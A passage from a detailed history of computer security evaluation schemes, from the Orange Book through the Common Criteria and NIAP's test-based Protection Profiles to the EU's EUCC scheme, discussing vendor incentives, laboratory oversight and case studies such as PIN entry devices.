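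Bundles also concentrate demand on a few ratings, so a vendor can spread the cost of development and evaluation over many sales. And bundles help inexperienced buyers see which features belong together. Without that guidance, someone could buy a product with sophisticated access controls but no audit log, and have no way to find out who had misused it.

But the Orange Book's bundled ratings gave vendors no credit for anything outside the bundle. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson had published a security model suited to businesses, which often care more about preventing improper changes to their records than about keeping them secret. A product designed around this model might not have qualified for an Orange Book rating, and if it had, its extra features would have earned no credit. LOCK, a government-funded project, aimed for features and assurance beyond A1, but the scale had no higher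 rating.

The National Computer Security Center replied that it was too early to rate integrity features because nobody had produced formal models of integrity policies. The council found this inconsistent, since the Orange Book did not require a formal policy model below B2 and most rated systems in commercial use were below that class. American Express and Electronic Data Systems did not wait for the government and wrote an extended version of C2 for business use, with requirements for network security and for scrambling stored passwords, according to UC Davis.

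Bundles also became outdated. As of 1991, the Center had not evaluated network software as part of any computer it rated, although customers would connect many of these computers to networks. Installing the software formally voided the rating and added security-critical code that no evaluator had examined.

The council recommended "somewhat" less bundled criteria, with optional guidelines to suggest sensible combinations, and thought ITSEC was a reasonable example. It believed bundles misled naive buyers into thinking that choosing a product with the right rating would solve a complex security problem, and it didn't accept that bundles protected them.

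But the council approved of ITSEC's separate ratings only "as long as assurance does not become a victim of commercial expediency". It did not describe how this might happen, but separate ratings could tempt vendors to provide less assurance. Under the Orange Book, a customer who demanded the features of B2 also got the evidence required for B2, whereas an ITSEC vendor could offer the same features at E1. The temptation would exist even if every requirement were a precise test, so a later fall in assurance would not by itself show that goal-based criteria were to blame.

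Looking back in *Musings on a Book of Orange*, Faigin approved of letting people choose requirements to match their threats, but thought this had lost some of the forethought that went into the bundles.

### The draft Federal Criteria

The United States began its own move away from bundling features with assurance in NIST and NSA's *Federal Criteria for Information Technology Security* (1992), a draft meant to replace the Orange Book. It had separate catalogues of requirements for a product's functions, for how developers build it, and for what evaluators do. Whoever wrote a Protection Profile would choose requirements from these catalogues to suit the expected threats and the intended use.

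About 120 organisations sent more than 20,000 comments, and about 128 people discussed them at a workshop in Maryland in June 1993. NIST and NSA's *Federal Criteria for Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings* (1993) record that the two agencies opened the meeting by announcing that they would join Canada and the Europeans in writing a single set of Common Criteria.

Participants liked the Protection Profile and wanted to keep it. They agreed that a profile should state what customers need, and a Security Target should state what one product provides and how. The draft included profiles that were supposed to reproduce the Orange Book's classes from C2 to A1, but participants thought those for B1 and above misrepresented the originals. One discussion group complained that the draft's profiles used only a third of the available components. The group also feared that people could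 combine sensible components into meaningless or even harmful requirements, because nobody had worked out rules for combining them.

Participants observed that evaluators' interpretations had continuously changed the Orange Book's requirements. They therefore wanted each profile's entry in the official register to include a "legislative history" of how people had resolved the profile's ambiguities. Evaluators could then have consulted earlier decisions, much as courts consult case law, and profile writers would not have had to foresee every problem.

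The other remark came from a single participant, who said that features were easier to sell than assurance and that consumers tended to buy assurance "only under duress". The proceedings state that, as a result, there might be many packages of features but few of assurance, and that most of those few would be simple third-party checks of vendors' claims. The remark is an opinion, not sales data, but it fits the weak demand for the Orange Book's upper classes. It also gives a commercial reason to take the National Research Council's warning seriously.

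### From a threat to an assurance requirement

The Common Criteria kept the Protection Profile and the Security Target. According to UC Davis, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Canada signed an arrangement in 1998 to recognise Common Criteria certificates, and the United States retired the Orange Book in 2000.

An author using the Common Criteria starts with a security problem and ends with evidence that a product solves it. For example, when a user deletes a file, the system may later give the same disk space to someone else with the leftover data still on it.

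1. **Threat.** A user creates a new file and finds parts of a colleague's deleted file in it. An organisation's own policy can take the place of a threat here, such as a rule that people may read only what they need for their work.
2. **Security objective.** The product must not release old information when it reuses storage.
3. **Functional requirement.** The author looks in a catalogue for an entry that would achieve the objective. A suitable one requires the product to make the previous contents of a resource unavailable when it allocates that resource again.
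4. **Assurance requirement.** The author chooses what the developer must supply and what the evaluator must do with it. The developer might have to provide a design description and test results, and the evaluator might have to check both and run some independent tests.

The author also has to write a rationale that traces every requirement to an objective, and every objective for the product to a threat or a policy. The objectives supplement the detailed requirements by explaining why each one is there and helping a reader notice if something is missing.

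The catalogue in Common Criteria's *Security functional requirements* (1999) is much broader than the Orange Book's list of features. It covers, for example, the integrity of stored data and rollback (undoing operations). Many entries contain blanks for a limit, a set of rules or a choice from a list. A profile can fill a blank for every product of the type it covers or leave it to be filled in the Security Target.

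A Security Target must summarise how the product meets each requirement, and may claim conformance to one or more Protection Profiles. The Common Criteria allows a Security Target that follows no profile, which gives vendors considerable control over what the evaluator examines. The evaluator assesses the Security Target first, then assesses the product against it.

### Seven assurance levels and a common methodology

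The Common Criteria groups its assurance requirements into seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, or EALs. None of them specifies any security features. UC Davis describes them, and their rough equivalents in the older schemes, as follows:

| Level | Name | What the evaluator mainly works from | Older equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Specifications of the functions and interfaces; user guidance | None |
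| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Also a basic description of the architecture, evidence of the developer's tests, and a search for vulnerabilities | C1, E1 |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Also a fuller description of the design, and controls on the development environment | C2, E2 |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Also a low-level design, a complete description of the interfaces, and part of the implementation, such as source code | B1, E3 |
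| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Also the full implementation and a semiformal specification of the functions | B2, E4 |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Also a formal policy model, a semiformal design, and a methodical search for vulnerabilities open to highly capable attackers | B3, E5 |
| EAL7 | Formally designed and tested | Also a formal specification and high-level design, and complete independent confirmation of the developer's test results | A1, E6 |

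B1, E3 and EAL4 are only roughly equivalent. At B1, the Orange Book required a team to analyse the source and object code of the whole trusted computing base. At E3, ITSEC required evaluation of the code for the security mechanisms, and at EAL4 the evaluator needed only a subset of the implementation. The written requirements for this middle grade therefore called for shallower evaluation in 1999 than in 1985. The change was in the assurance requirements, which do not depend on whether a profile states objectives.

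The participating governments wrote a Common Evaluation Methodology, with detailed guidelines for EAL1 to EAL4, to keep laboratories in different countries consistent. It made the evaluator's job more specific by breaking it into units of work. But one methodology had to serve every type of product, so it could specify how to examine a design document but not which attacks to try on a firewall. There were no equally detailed common guidelines for EAL5 and above.

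### C2 restated in 1999

If certification lost rigour because profiles stated objectives, the loss should be visible where a profile replaced an Orange Book class. NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999) allows a direct comparison because it replaced C2 in new evaluations. NSA derived the profile from C2 and described its features and assurance as equivalent to those of C2. According to the sec-certs catalogue entry *Controlled Access Protection Profile, Version 1.d*, the profile requires EAL3 and remained valid until December 2009.

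Object reuse, the requirement thought to have kept IBM's RACF from getting a C2 rating, barely changed. Under the Orange Book, a program that obtained storage released back to the system could not have access to any information an earlier program had produced, even in encrypted form. The system also had to revoke all authorisations to the old contents before reassigning the storage.

The profile begins with the objective that the product must not release information in a protected resource "when the resource is recycled". Two functional requirements follow from this objective. The product must make a resource's old contents unavailable when it allocates the resource to an object, such as a file, and when it allocates the resource to a subject, such as a running program. The catalogue had no requirement for subjects, so NSA wrote one.

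A note extends both requirements to encrypted data and to stored attributes, such as access settings. It also allows a developer to clear storage when a program releases it, without waiting for the next allocation, provided that nothing new can accumulate there in the meantime. The Orange Book had left this timing open. The new version drops the separate sentence about revoking authorisations but is otherwise slightly more exact.

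The audit requirements changed much more. The Orange Book required a C2 system to be able to record logins, the opening of files and similar objects, deletions, and the actions of operators and administrators. It also required "other security relevant events", which left evaluators to decide what else counted. NSA replaced this with a table that lists events for 22 of the profile's 32 functional requirements. The listed events include changes to the system clock, failed attempts to read the audit log, and changes to the audit settings while auditing is running.

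Some other C2 requirements became more exact and some became vaguer:

| Subject | Orange Book, C2 | Controlled Access Protection Profile | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit log | No requirement | The system warns the administrator at a limit set in the Security Target, and can block users' auditable actions when the log is full | New |
| Strength of login | A "protected mechanism (e.g., passwords)" | The chance of a correct random guess is below 1 in 1,000,000 for one attempt and below 1 in 100,000 for a minute of attempts | More exact |
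| Objects under access control | "Named objects (e.g., files and programs)" | A definition of named objects; the Security Target lists them and justifies any exclusions | More exact, but the vendor makes the list |
| Design documents | The philosophy of protection, how the product carries it out, and the interfaces between modules | A description of every external interface, with effects and error messages, and a design divided into subsystems | More exact, but "subsystem" is left open |
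| Stored passwords | No unauthorised user may access them | Only authorised people may set or change them | Vaguer |

The fuller design documents probably reflect what evaluators were already demanding in the 1980s. UC Davis calls the gradual growth of the Orange Book's requirements "criteria creep". Writing the extra demands into the criteria at least let vendors see them in advance.

The evaluator judged the product against the detailed requirements. NSA instructed the evaluator to determine that the product's functional specification and high-level design were each "an accurate and complete instantiation" of the functional requirements. NSA used the objectives in the rationale to justify each requirement. A vendor whose system left old data in new files could not have passed by arguing that the system met the objective another way.

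However, neither document prescribes a test for object reuse by specifying how many files the tester must delete or how much of the disk to search for remnants. Both therefore use goal-based criteria, although narrow ones. The criterion for object reuse was already a goal in the Orange Book, and remained one in 1999.

The comparison counts against the second proposition, that stated objectives made the Common Criteria lose rigour, but it has limits. NSA had run the Orange Book scheme and was trying to preserve C2, so its profile was probably more faithful than most. C2 was also near the bottom of the scale and had little rigour to lose. And the wording of a requirement doesn't show how hard an evaluator worked to check it.

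### Protections that became assumptions

Faigin also noticed that some requirements were lost because people knew them from the Orange Book and did not always write them into newer criteria. *Musings on a Book of Orange* gives two examples, the protection of authentication data (such as stored passwords) and the separation of running programs from one another. Faigin thought neither was still explicit in the Common Criteria: "People assume they are there, but they are not." He also asked whether anyone tested for them.

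The 1999 profile supports the example about passwords. The Orange Book forbade all unauthorised access to them, including reading. NSA's requirement in the profile covers only setting and changing passwords, yet the rationale says this requirement helps keep the data confidential. NSA apparently took protection against reading for granted. An evaluator could still have objected to a readable password file by citing a note elsewhere in the profile, which says that observing the security system's data must not cause the system to fail. But the evaluator would have had to argue that the note applied, whereas a readable password file plainly violated the Orange Book.

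The profile explicitly requires the security system to protect itself from interference and to keep other programs separate, which does not support Faigin's observation about the separation of programs. The profile is more explicit here than the C2 text, since the Orange Book did not require distinct address spaces for separate processes until B1. Faigin was writing in 2013 about the Common Criteria in general, and the observation may fit other profiles or later versions better.

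The profile also explicitly assumes competent and well-meaning administrators, cooperative users, and connections only to systems under the same management and security policy. NSA stated that the profile was not intended to protect against determined attacks by hostile and well-funded attackers. The National Research Council had complained in 1991 that evaluated computers came without network software. Eight years later, the replacement for C2 still had no requirements specific to networks, so a product could meet every requirement in the audit table without an evaluator considering an attack from the internet.

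## Common Criteria evaluation by laboratories that vendors pay, 1999 to 2009

Under the Orange Book, the US government evaluated products at its own expense and was the main customer relying on the results. Vendors paid commercial laboratories to do most of the evaluation work under the Common Criteria, an arrangement European governments had introduced under ITSEC to save public money and create a more competitive market. Anderson (2008), in the textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance*, called this arrangement "a pernicious innovation" and thought nobody had properly considered the incentives.

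Vendors needed a certificate to sell to the US military and intelligence agencies. From July 2002, federal policy required agencies to buy evaluated security products for national security systems, such as those that handle classified information, though agencies could sometimes defer compliance. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, complained in Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) that the evaluation process had become "a procurement checklist".

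Two official reviews from early 2006 describe how the US scheme worked. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *Information Assurance* (2006). Larsen, Burton and colleagues (2006) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre, wrote *Summary of the Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)*, which examines whether the scheme was dealing with security flaws in commercial software. NIAP ran the scheme. NSA and NIST had founded it in 1997, but by 2006 NSA was doing nearly all the work.

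### The vendor writes the Security Target

The vendor chose which features the laboratory would examine, the assurance level, and whether to follow a Protection Profile. It could reduce what it had to prove by claiming less. Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) counted 186 certified products, of which 90 were at EAL2, 33 at EAL3, 53 at EAL4 and only five above EAL4.

A narrow target could leave out most of what a customer would use. According to Anderson, vendors typically had operating systems evaluated as workstations with no network connection or removable media. Larsen and colleagues also found products evaluated in unusual configurations that revealed little about their performance in normal use.

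GAO reported that the vendor could also narrow the evaluation after it began, by removing a feature in which the laboratory had found a flaw. The vendor had to fix any flaws in the features that remained. If a firewall had a serious hole in its remote administration, for example, the vendor could either repair the hole or drop remote administration from the Security Target and sell the same firewall with a certificate. The certificate would be accurate, but only a buyer who read the Security Target closely would learn that it did not cover remote administration.

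Larsen and colleagues heard from experienced evaluators that vendors usually found it easier to reduce a claim than to change the product. They did not have enough data to say how often this happened. They pointed out that a vendor following a Protection Profile could not reduce its claims below the profile's, and recommended that the Defense Department keep requiring profiles. In this respect the profiles were a safeguard, although in the pessimistic history they are the cause of the loss of rigour.

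### The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory

The United States had ten accredited laboratories in 2006, and each vendor chose one and negotiated the fee with it. A laboratory that wanted repeat business had a reason to be quick and undemanding. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Route Fifty that vendors were "walking down the street to a second evaluator" when the first would not give them what they wanted, but he named no vendor or laboratory.

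Vendors could also use foreign laboratories. By February 2006, 22 countries recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4, and nine of them issued certificates. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, claimed that some foreign laboratories were "making a fortune" because they were easier than American ones.

Governments tried to counter this pressure by accrediting the laboratories. In the United States, accreditation required an on-site assessment and proficiency tests, and NIST reviewed each laboratory every year. A laboratory that did poor work could in principle lose its right to evaluate, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case where this had happened. They also reported that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business.

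The lack of revocations is hard to interpret. Officials may have privately corrected problems at weak laboratories before revocation became necessary, or they may have been unwilling to damage confidence in certificates already issued. Either way, a laboratory deciding how strictly to evaluate a paying customer's product had no public example of a laboratory being punished for laxity.

### The vendor supplies documents and the laboratory examines them

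Next, the vendor had to give the laboratory descriptions of the design, test records and other evidence. Laboratories told GAO that vendors took about six months on average to complete these documents before testing could begin. NIAP wanted to evaluate finished products, so vendors often wrote much of this material after designing the product. As under the Orange Book, documents written that late could not guide the programmers.

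The rules allowed a laboratory to write the evidence for a product and then evaluate the same product. Larsen and colleagues considered this open to abuse because the laboratory would be judging its own work.

Paller criticised evaluators for "testing the paperwork". Laboratories tested security functions even at EAL1, so Route Fifty's similar report that EAL1 to EAL4 required no evaluation of the software itself goes too far. Jarvis (2004), in a blog post answering Shapiro, quoted the official methodology for EAL4, which required the evaluator to test some of the security functions, repeat some of the developer's tests, and look independently for vulnerabilities that an attacker with low attack potential could exploit. The evaluator relied partly on their own judgement to choose which part of the implementation to examine.

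This left laboratories considerable room to decide how much work to do. Larsen and colleagues found that the common methodology and the Protection Profiles both "often omit detailed testing requirements". They also noted that evaluations at EAL4 and below did not require automated source code review, which they thought could catch many common flaws. These findings are some of the best evidence for the second proposition, that goals caused the loss of rigour. But Larsen and colleagues treated missing test requirements as one problem among many, and did not measure how much this problem mattered compared with who chose the laboratory or how little oversight it received.

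### A government body certifies the product

Government reviewers called validators checked the laboratory's work, and NIAP decided whether to issue a certificate. NIAP published a validation report, but the laboratory's own evaluation report remained secret, so customers had to trust that the validators had read the evidence carefully.

The validators were overstretched. GAO reported that NIAP lost about ten of them in fiscal year 2005 and that a replacement took one to two years to train. The number of products under evaluation rose from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in February 2006. If validators had sent more work back to the laboratories, they would have lengthened a queue that agencies already found too long. Larsen and colleagues concluded that tight budgets and a shortage of qualified staff had limited oversight.

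A government could also have political reasons to accept a weak evaluation. Anderson describes a dispute over electronic tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel. He says French officials wrote a lenient Protection Profile, which the British government opposed, and sent it to a British laboratory that knew nothing about smartcards. Once the laboratory had approved it, Britain could either accept weaker road safety standards or undermine confidence in the Common Criteria, and it accepted the evaluation. Anderson was a critic of the scheme and involved in several disputes about it, but his account shows how a certifier can have a reason not to overrule a laboratory.

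Shapiro wanted vendors to publish the full evidence, including source code, so customers could check evaluations themselves. Most vendors would have refused. In GCN's *In defense of common criteria* (2007), Mary Ann Davidson of the software company Oracle insisted that vendors must keep control of their source code. Under the existing system, a vendor's contract with its laboratory protected the code, and the vendor did not have to give it to anyone else.

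### The PIN entry devices

In late 2007, researchers at the University of Cambridge examined two widely used PIN entry devices, the terminals where shoppers type the secret number for a payment card. These terminals must stop criminals from attaching a tap that records the PIN and card details, which are enough to make a copy of the card that works in some cash machines.

The British Protection Profile for these terminals, quoted by Murdoch and colleagues, required a terminal to resist "any PIN tapping device" by detecting the attack "with a high probability" or by responding automatically so that the security policy still held. The Ingenico i3300, which the manufacturer advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation, did neither. It had a compartment at the back where an attacker could hide a tap. With only a paper clip and a small opening in the casing, the attacker could connect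 the tap to a line that carried PINs and card details unencrypted.

The researchers could not find out which laboratory had evaluated the terminal, and nobody would show them the report. They later learned that a licensed laboratory had done the evaluation but that no government body had certified the result. APACS, the trade association of the British payments industry, ran its own scheme and called its approved terminals "evaluated" rather than "certified", but vendors still claimed that their terminals were certified.

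The profile's wording probably did some harm. It did not define "high probability" with a figure, list the attacks to try or set a minimum time for trying them. Anderson considered the profile impossible to meet, presumably because no terminal can resist every possible tap. If so, a laboratory could pass a terminal only by overlooking some attacks, and the profile did not specify which ones.

But vague wording can hardly explain the whole failure. On any reasonable reading, a terminal that fails to detect a paper clip on its data line does not detect taps with a high probability. A more exact criterion did no better. Visa had separately approved both terminals under rules that, according to IT Pro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked*, required that planting a bug should take 10 hours or cost more than $25,000. *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson,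 2009) found both easy to compromise. Visa's threshold was numerical, but someone still had to think of the right attack to measure against it.

No official certifier reviewed the laboratory's work, so the main check on it was missing. While the laboratory's name was secret, outsiders also could not ask for its licence to be withdrawn. A competent reviewer would probably have asked how the laboratory had tested for taps. However, GCHQ, the British intelligence agency responsible for the Common Criteria in the UK, had approved the Protection Profile, according to a University of Cambridge press release (2008). A government certifier might therefore have accepted the same weak evaluation.

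The case is stronger evidence about oversight than about goals. It also provides little evidence about how well certification worked when governments took part, because this terminal never went through government certification. When the researchers asked what would change, GCHQ answered that nobody had registered the evaluation with it, and Visa refused to withdraw its approval. Ingenico replied that the attack was technically difficult and required specialist knowledge.

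### Windows 2000 and its cooperative users

Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in 2002. Windows followed the Controlled Access Protection Profile, NSA's replacement for the Orange Book's C2 class. The profile required only EAL3, and the laboratory had to examine more evidence for EAL4.

Shapiro objected that the certificate meant little because the profile assumed that users were not hostile. GAO likewise described the profile as protecting against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. That might have been enough for an office where colleagues occasionally opened each other's files, but many Windows computers were connected to the internet, where outsiders attacked them deliberately. The higher assurance level gave buyers more reason to believe that Windows met the profile, but it did not make the profile suitable for computers exposed to those attacks.

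Jarvis's reply had merit, because EAL4 required an independent search for vulnerabilities as well as a review of documents. But the evaluator only had to show that the product resisted attackers with low attack potential. By 2007 Shapiro had extended the criticism to every level up to EAL5, which he called "not good enough for commercial or military use".

The choice of which threats to consider mattered more here than goal-based wording, and Microsoft could choose a profile with mild threats. The profile's assumptions about users were explicit, and many of its requirements were quite exact. If NSA had replaced every requirement with a prescribed test but kept the same assumptions, the certificate would still have been little evidence of resistance to determined attackers.

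### What evaluations cost and achieved

Laboratories gave GAO sample figures for evaluations at EAL2 to EAL4. GAO's charts put the cost to vendors at no more than $350,000 and the time at no more than 25 months. A lecture from the University of Texas, *Common Criteria Evaluations*, gives a wider range:

| Level | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EAL2 | $100,000 to $170,000 | 4 to 6 months |
| EAL4 | $300,000 to $750,000 | 1 to 2 years |

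Vendors and laboratories also measured the length of an evaluation differently. Laboratories counted from the signing of the contract to the end of testing, while vendors counted from their decision to seek evaluation until they received the certificate, which included choosing a laboratory and writing the documents. Daniel Kent of the network equipment maker Cisco told Nextgov that 10 to 18 months was common and that six months should be the maximum. By the time a product had its certificate, the vendor might already be selling a newer version. Of the 18 agencies in GAO's survey that had bought evaluated products, 10 said the products on the list were not the latest versions.

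The benefit to vendors from this spending is less clear. NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly all products and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory had found flaws in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said that evaluation had improved how they developed products, and 15 of the 18 agencies reported benefits from buying evaluated products.

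Most of these encouraging answers came from people who ran the scheme or sold products through it. An average of two or three fixes also does not measure how serious the flaws were or how many remained. NIAP had not systematically collected data on flaws and fixes, partly because laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with vendors. GAO recommended that NIAP consider gathering and publishing summary figures. The Defense Department agreed, and said NIAP had been collecting some figures informally since 2004 and was now requiring more detailed reports from laboratories.

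Larsen and colleagues also found too little evidence to weigh the scheme's costs against its benefits. They reviewed 756 comments from interviews, a public forum and other contributions, and considered options ranging from abolishing NIAP to replacing it with a new approach. They concluded that NIAP provided "a useful and significant service" and found no reliable evidence that any alternative was clearly better. Their minimum recommendation was to restore NIAP to its original scope with enough money to do the work. They also wanted vulnerability testing at the lower assurance levels and more use of automated tools.

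### The defenders' replies

Some defenders thought that critics had forgotten the earlier system. Davidson observed in GCN that many complaining vendors "did not experience the pre-Common Criteria days", when a company might have to repeat an evaluation for each country. Davidson also opposed national variants because they would bring this duplication back. Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, borrowed Churchill's remark about democracy to sum up Richard Smith's findings, calling the Common Criteria the worst evaluation scheme except for all the others that people had tried. Smith was a computer scientist who had worked on evaluations for a security company.

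The laboratory atsec argued that much of the delay was avoidable. Its chief scientist, Helmut Kurth, told Nextgov that testing could take as little as two to four weeks if the laboratory worked alongside the developers. This would also have reduced the problem of documents written after the fact, but NIAP's director, Audrey Dale of NSA, did not want to evaluate unfinished products. Salvatore La Pietra, atsec's president, blamed agencies for not learning how to use the scheme. In a reply to GAO, atsec (2006) said its own evaluations already dealt with some of the problems in the report. As a laboratory, atsec had an interest in defending the scheme, but Kurth also criticised the scheme for having no agreed way to keep certificates valid when products changed.

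Dale acknowledged the vendors' frustration and told Route Fifty that NIAP was considering "all kinds of alternatives". Even Shapiro thought the scheme itself was sound and that evaluation was no worse than other kinds of inspection. He complained that it cost too much for what it achieved and that outsiders could not confirm the results.

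## The return to prescribed tests, 2009 to 2026

In October 2009 NIAP began to replace assurance levels with standard Protection Profiles. *EAL Certification is Dead*, by the vendor Forum Systems, blames the change on vendors that advertised a level without mentioning how narrow their Security Targets were. Competition made this worse. *NIAP’s Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, by Corsec, a consultancy that guides vendors through certification, describes an "arms race" in which vendors matched or beat their competitors' levels, up to EAL4, the highest level recognized internationally.

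The US also dropped its more demanding profiles. In *New NIAP Strategy on the Horizon*, Carothers (2009) reported in June that the scheme would eliminate its "medium robustness" profiles, the middle tier of government requirements. Because of problems with maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity, NSA withdrew its high-robustness profile for separation kernels, small operating system cores that keep programs strictly apart.

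According to Lipner, some other countries were also doubting the effectiveness of their Common Criteria schemes as early as 2005, because independent researchers kept finding vulnerabilities in commercial products and evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. He says the member countries considered several alternatives and eventually decided that detailed examination of products, and the design documents it required, brought no benefit. They chose instead to specify features narrowly, along with the tests that would verify them.

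NIAP's new profiles pair each requirement with evaluation activities, which specify what the laboratory should examine or test. According to NIAP (2023), government agencies, vendors, academics and laboratories write the profiles together in technical communities. The laboratory atsec had published Krummeck's criticism of robot-like evaluation in 2012. But atsec (2013) argued that it made little sense to have evaluators follow a vague "attack potential calculation" when a profile's authors could tailor the activities to the technology.

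In fiscal year 2024 the scheme had 52 profiles and completed 81 evaluations. Network devices made up 48 percent of the evaluations, application software 26 percent, and operating systems, once the main subject of the Orange Book, 5 percent (Rolf 2025, *US NIAP Overview*).

### Exact conformance

A standard profile would have achieved little if vendors could still adjust its requirements. atsec's *As You Like It!* (2017) traces three degrees of conformance back to the 2005 version of the Common Criteria:

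- **Demonstrable:** the profile describes a security problem and general guidelines for solving it, and a vendor may specify a different solution.
- **Strict:** the vendor must adopt the profile's requirements but may add more, provided they do not weaken the originals.
- **Exact:** the vendor must use the profile's requirements as written, without adding others.

Exact conformance disappeared from the standard in 2006, but some national schemes revived it starting in 2011. Like strict conformance, it stops a vendor from dropping a required feature after the laboratory finds a flaw in it.

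Vendors can still choose among options that the profile sets out. For example, an operating system may protect its network connections with any of several protocols, and each choice adds its own requirements and tests. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified a version of SUSE Linux against the US operating system profile and two extra packages of requirements, for the TLS and SSH protocols (BSI, 2026).

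The ban on additions makes certificates easier to compare, but a vendor whose product has stronger protection than the profile requires gets no credit for it. The National Research Council criticized the Orange Book for the same reason in 1991. An exact-conformance profile is in effect bundled criteria for one type of product.

By atsec's count, the share of Common Criteria evaluations that claimed a profile rose from under 5 percent to over 70 percent in the ten years to 2017. Exact conformance accounted for about 30 percent of all evaluations.

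### Two decisions in 2014

In 2014 the countries that recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates revised their arrangement. They had previously accepted evaluations up to EAL4, whether or not the product followed a profile. Now a certificate gets full recognition only if the evaluation was based on a collaborative Protection Profile or went no higher than EAL2. An international technical community writes each collaborative profile and several schemes approve it. These profiles can include requirements from levels up to EAL4. Vendors can still use an EAL4 certificate that isn't based on one, but other members need only recognise the part up to EAL2, so vendors who sell abroad have less reason to pay for the rest.

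The same year, NIAP published a statement on general-purpose operating systems. In Lipner's summary, NIAP held that the security benefit of evaluating them broadly did not justify the cost, and that future evaluations would consist of tightly specified tests of particular features. Lipner calls this a further reversal of the Orange Book's direction.

The *General-Purpose Operating System Protection Profile*, which NIAP in the United States and BSI in Germany developed together, shows what NIAP gave up. Version 3.9 had an 84-page volume on how to evaluate a product. It prescribed assurance activities, an earlier name for evaluation activities, and covered the architectural design document that a developer would supply. NIAP issued version 4.0, a "significant revision", in August 2015.

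### One requirement and its six tests

The SUSE certificate cites version 4.3 of NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022). One requirement, FDP_ACF_EXT.1, covers the oldest problem in this history, keeping one user out of another's files. The system must have access controls that "can prohibit unprivileged users from accessing files and directories owned by other users".

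The laboratory first reads the vendor's description of its access rules, which forms part of the Security Target. The description must be so complete that, for every combination of a user and a file, the evaluator can tell whether the system will allow access. The evaluator then creates two ordinary user accounts and runs six tests:

| Test | Who acts | Action | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
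| 26 | Second user | Read a file in the first user's home directory | Denied |
| 27 | Second user | Modify such a file | Denied |
| 28 | Second user | Delete such a file | Denied |
| 29 | First user | Create a file in the second user's home directory | Denied |
| 30 | First user | Modify the first user's own file | Accepted |
| 31 | First user | Delete the first user's own file | Accepted |

Tests 30 and 31 catch a system that would pass the others by refusing everyone. The whole set probably takes less than an hour, and two laboratories should get the same results. A customer with a copy of the product could repeat the tests, which partly answers Shapiro's complaint that outsiders could not confirm evaluations.

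The requirement covers only files and directories, which avoids the old dispute over the Orange Book's "named objects". But it doesn't make anyone test access to the channels between programs either.

### What the tests miss

In all six tests, the evaluator logs in normally and requests a file, and the system grants or refuses the request. An attacker would look for a way to get access without making that request. Until 2016, for example, Linux had a timing flaw, nicknamed Dirty COW, that let an ordinary user write to protected files and take over the machine by repeating two operations at just the right moments. A system with this flaw would pass tests 26 to 31, because its access controls worked for ordinary requests.

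An evaluator might suspect such a flaw after studying the design or the source code, but the profile doesn't provide for such study. The evaluator works from the manuals and the vendor's description in the Security Target, and NIAP states that no additional functional specification is necessary. The documentation is adequate if the evaluator has enough information to carry out the prescribed activities.

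The profile does require a separate vulnerability assessment. However, sec-certs' *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems Version 4.3* lists the profile's overall level as EAL1, the lowest. At that level the evaluator looks for potential vulnerabilities in public sources and tests whether an attacker with basic abilities could exploit them. This can catch a published flaw that the vendor has not fixed, but is unlikely to uncover a new one. The profile partly compensates by requiring the developer to explain how it delivers timely security updates, which EAL1 does not require.

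Some of the evaluation activities are also less exact than the file tests. For the encryption of stored passwords and keys, the evaluator checks the vendor's description and the developer documentation but runs no numbered test. Test 79 is closer to a goal than to a procedure. It requires the evaluator to ensure that no available interface lets a remote user start an administrative session outside the protected channel. The evaluator is to follow the product's guidance, but no finite list of attempts could prove that such an interface doesn't exist.

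The profile can also omit a protection. The Orange Book's C2 class and NSA's 1999 profile both required systems to clear reused storage. Version 4.3 requires the system to destroy old cryptographic keys, but its section on user data requires only access control. The clearing of ordinary data may have been taken for granted, as Faigin suspected had happened with other Orange Book protections. Evaluators who follow the prescribed activities exactly will not check whether the system clears it.

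### Attack-based testing in Europe

European schemes kept the higher assurance levels, most notably for smart cards such as bank cards and electronic passports. A thief can take a stolen card to a laboratory and attack its chip, so evaluators test the chip in a laboratory too. They measure its power consumption to deduce its keys, fire lasers at it to cause errors, and probe its circuits directly.

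The evaluator scores the difficulty of each successful attack, giving points for the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge of the product and access to samples it required. The product fails if any of these attacks scores below the threshold for its claimed level. At the highest step of vulnerability analysis, a chip must resist attackers with "high" attack potential.

This criterion is goal-based because it states what kind of attacker the product must withstand and leaves evaluators to find the attacks. Evaluators start from a shared catalogue of attack methods, which laboratories, chip makers and certification bodies maintain. These groups also agree how to score the attacks, so evaluators in different countries have common examples to compare with. The evaluators of PIN entry devices in Britain also had a goal, but their profile listed no attacks. Certified chips have still had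 serious flaws, but the method shows that criteria can both state a goal and require deep evaluation.

The European Union has written this approach into law. Its Common Criteria certification scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and is replacing the national schemes. It has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how thoroughly evaluators search for vulnerabilities. The first two of the Common Criteria's five steps of vulnerability analysis count as substantial, and the other three count as high. Smart cards and similar devices are one of the scheme's technical domains and have their own supporting documents on attacks.

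The split between America and Europe is not absolute. atsec's list of certificates for 2026 includes these:

| Product | Scheme | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Apple macOS 26 | NIAP, United States | Protection Profile |
| SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15 SP7 | BSI, Germany | Protection Profile |
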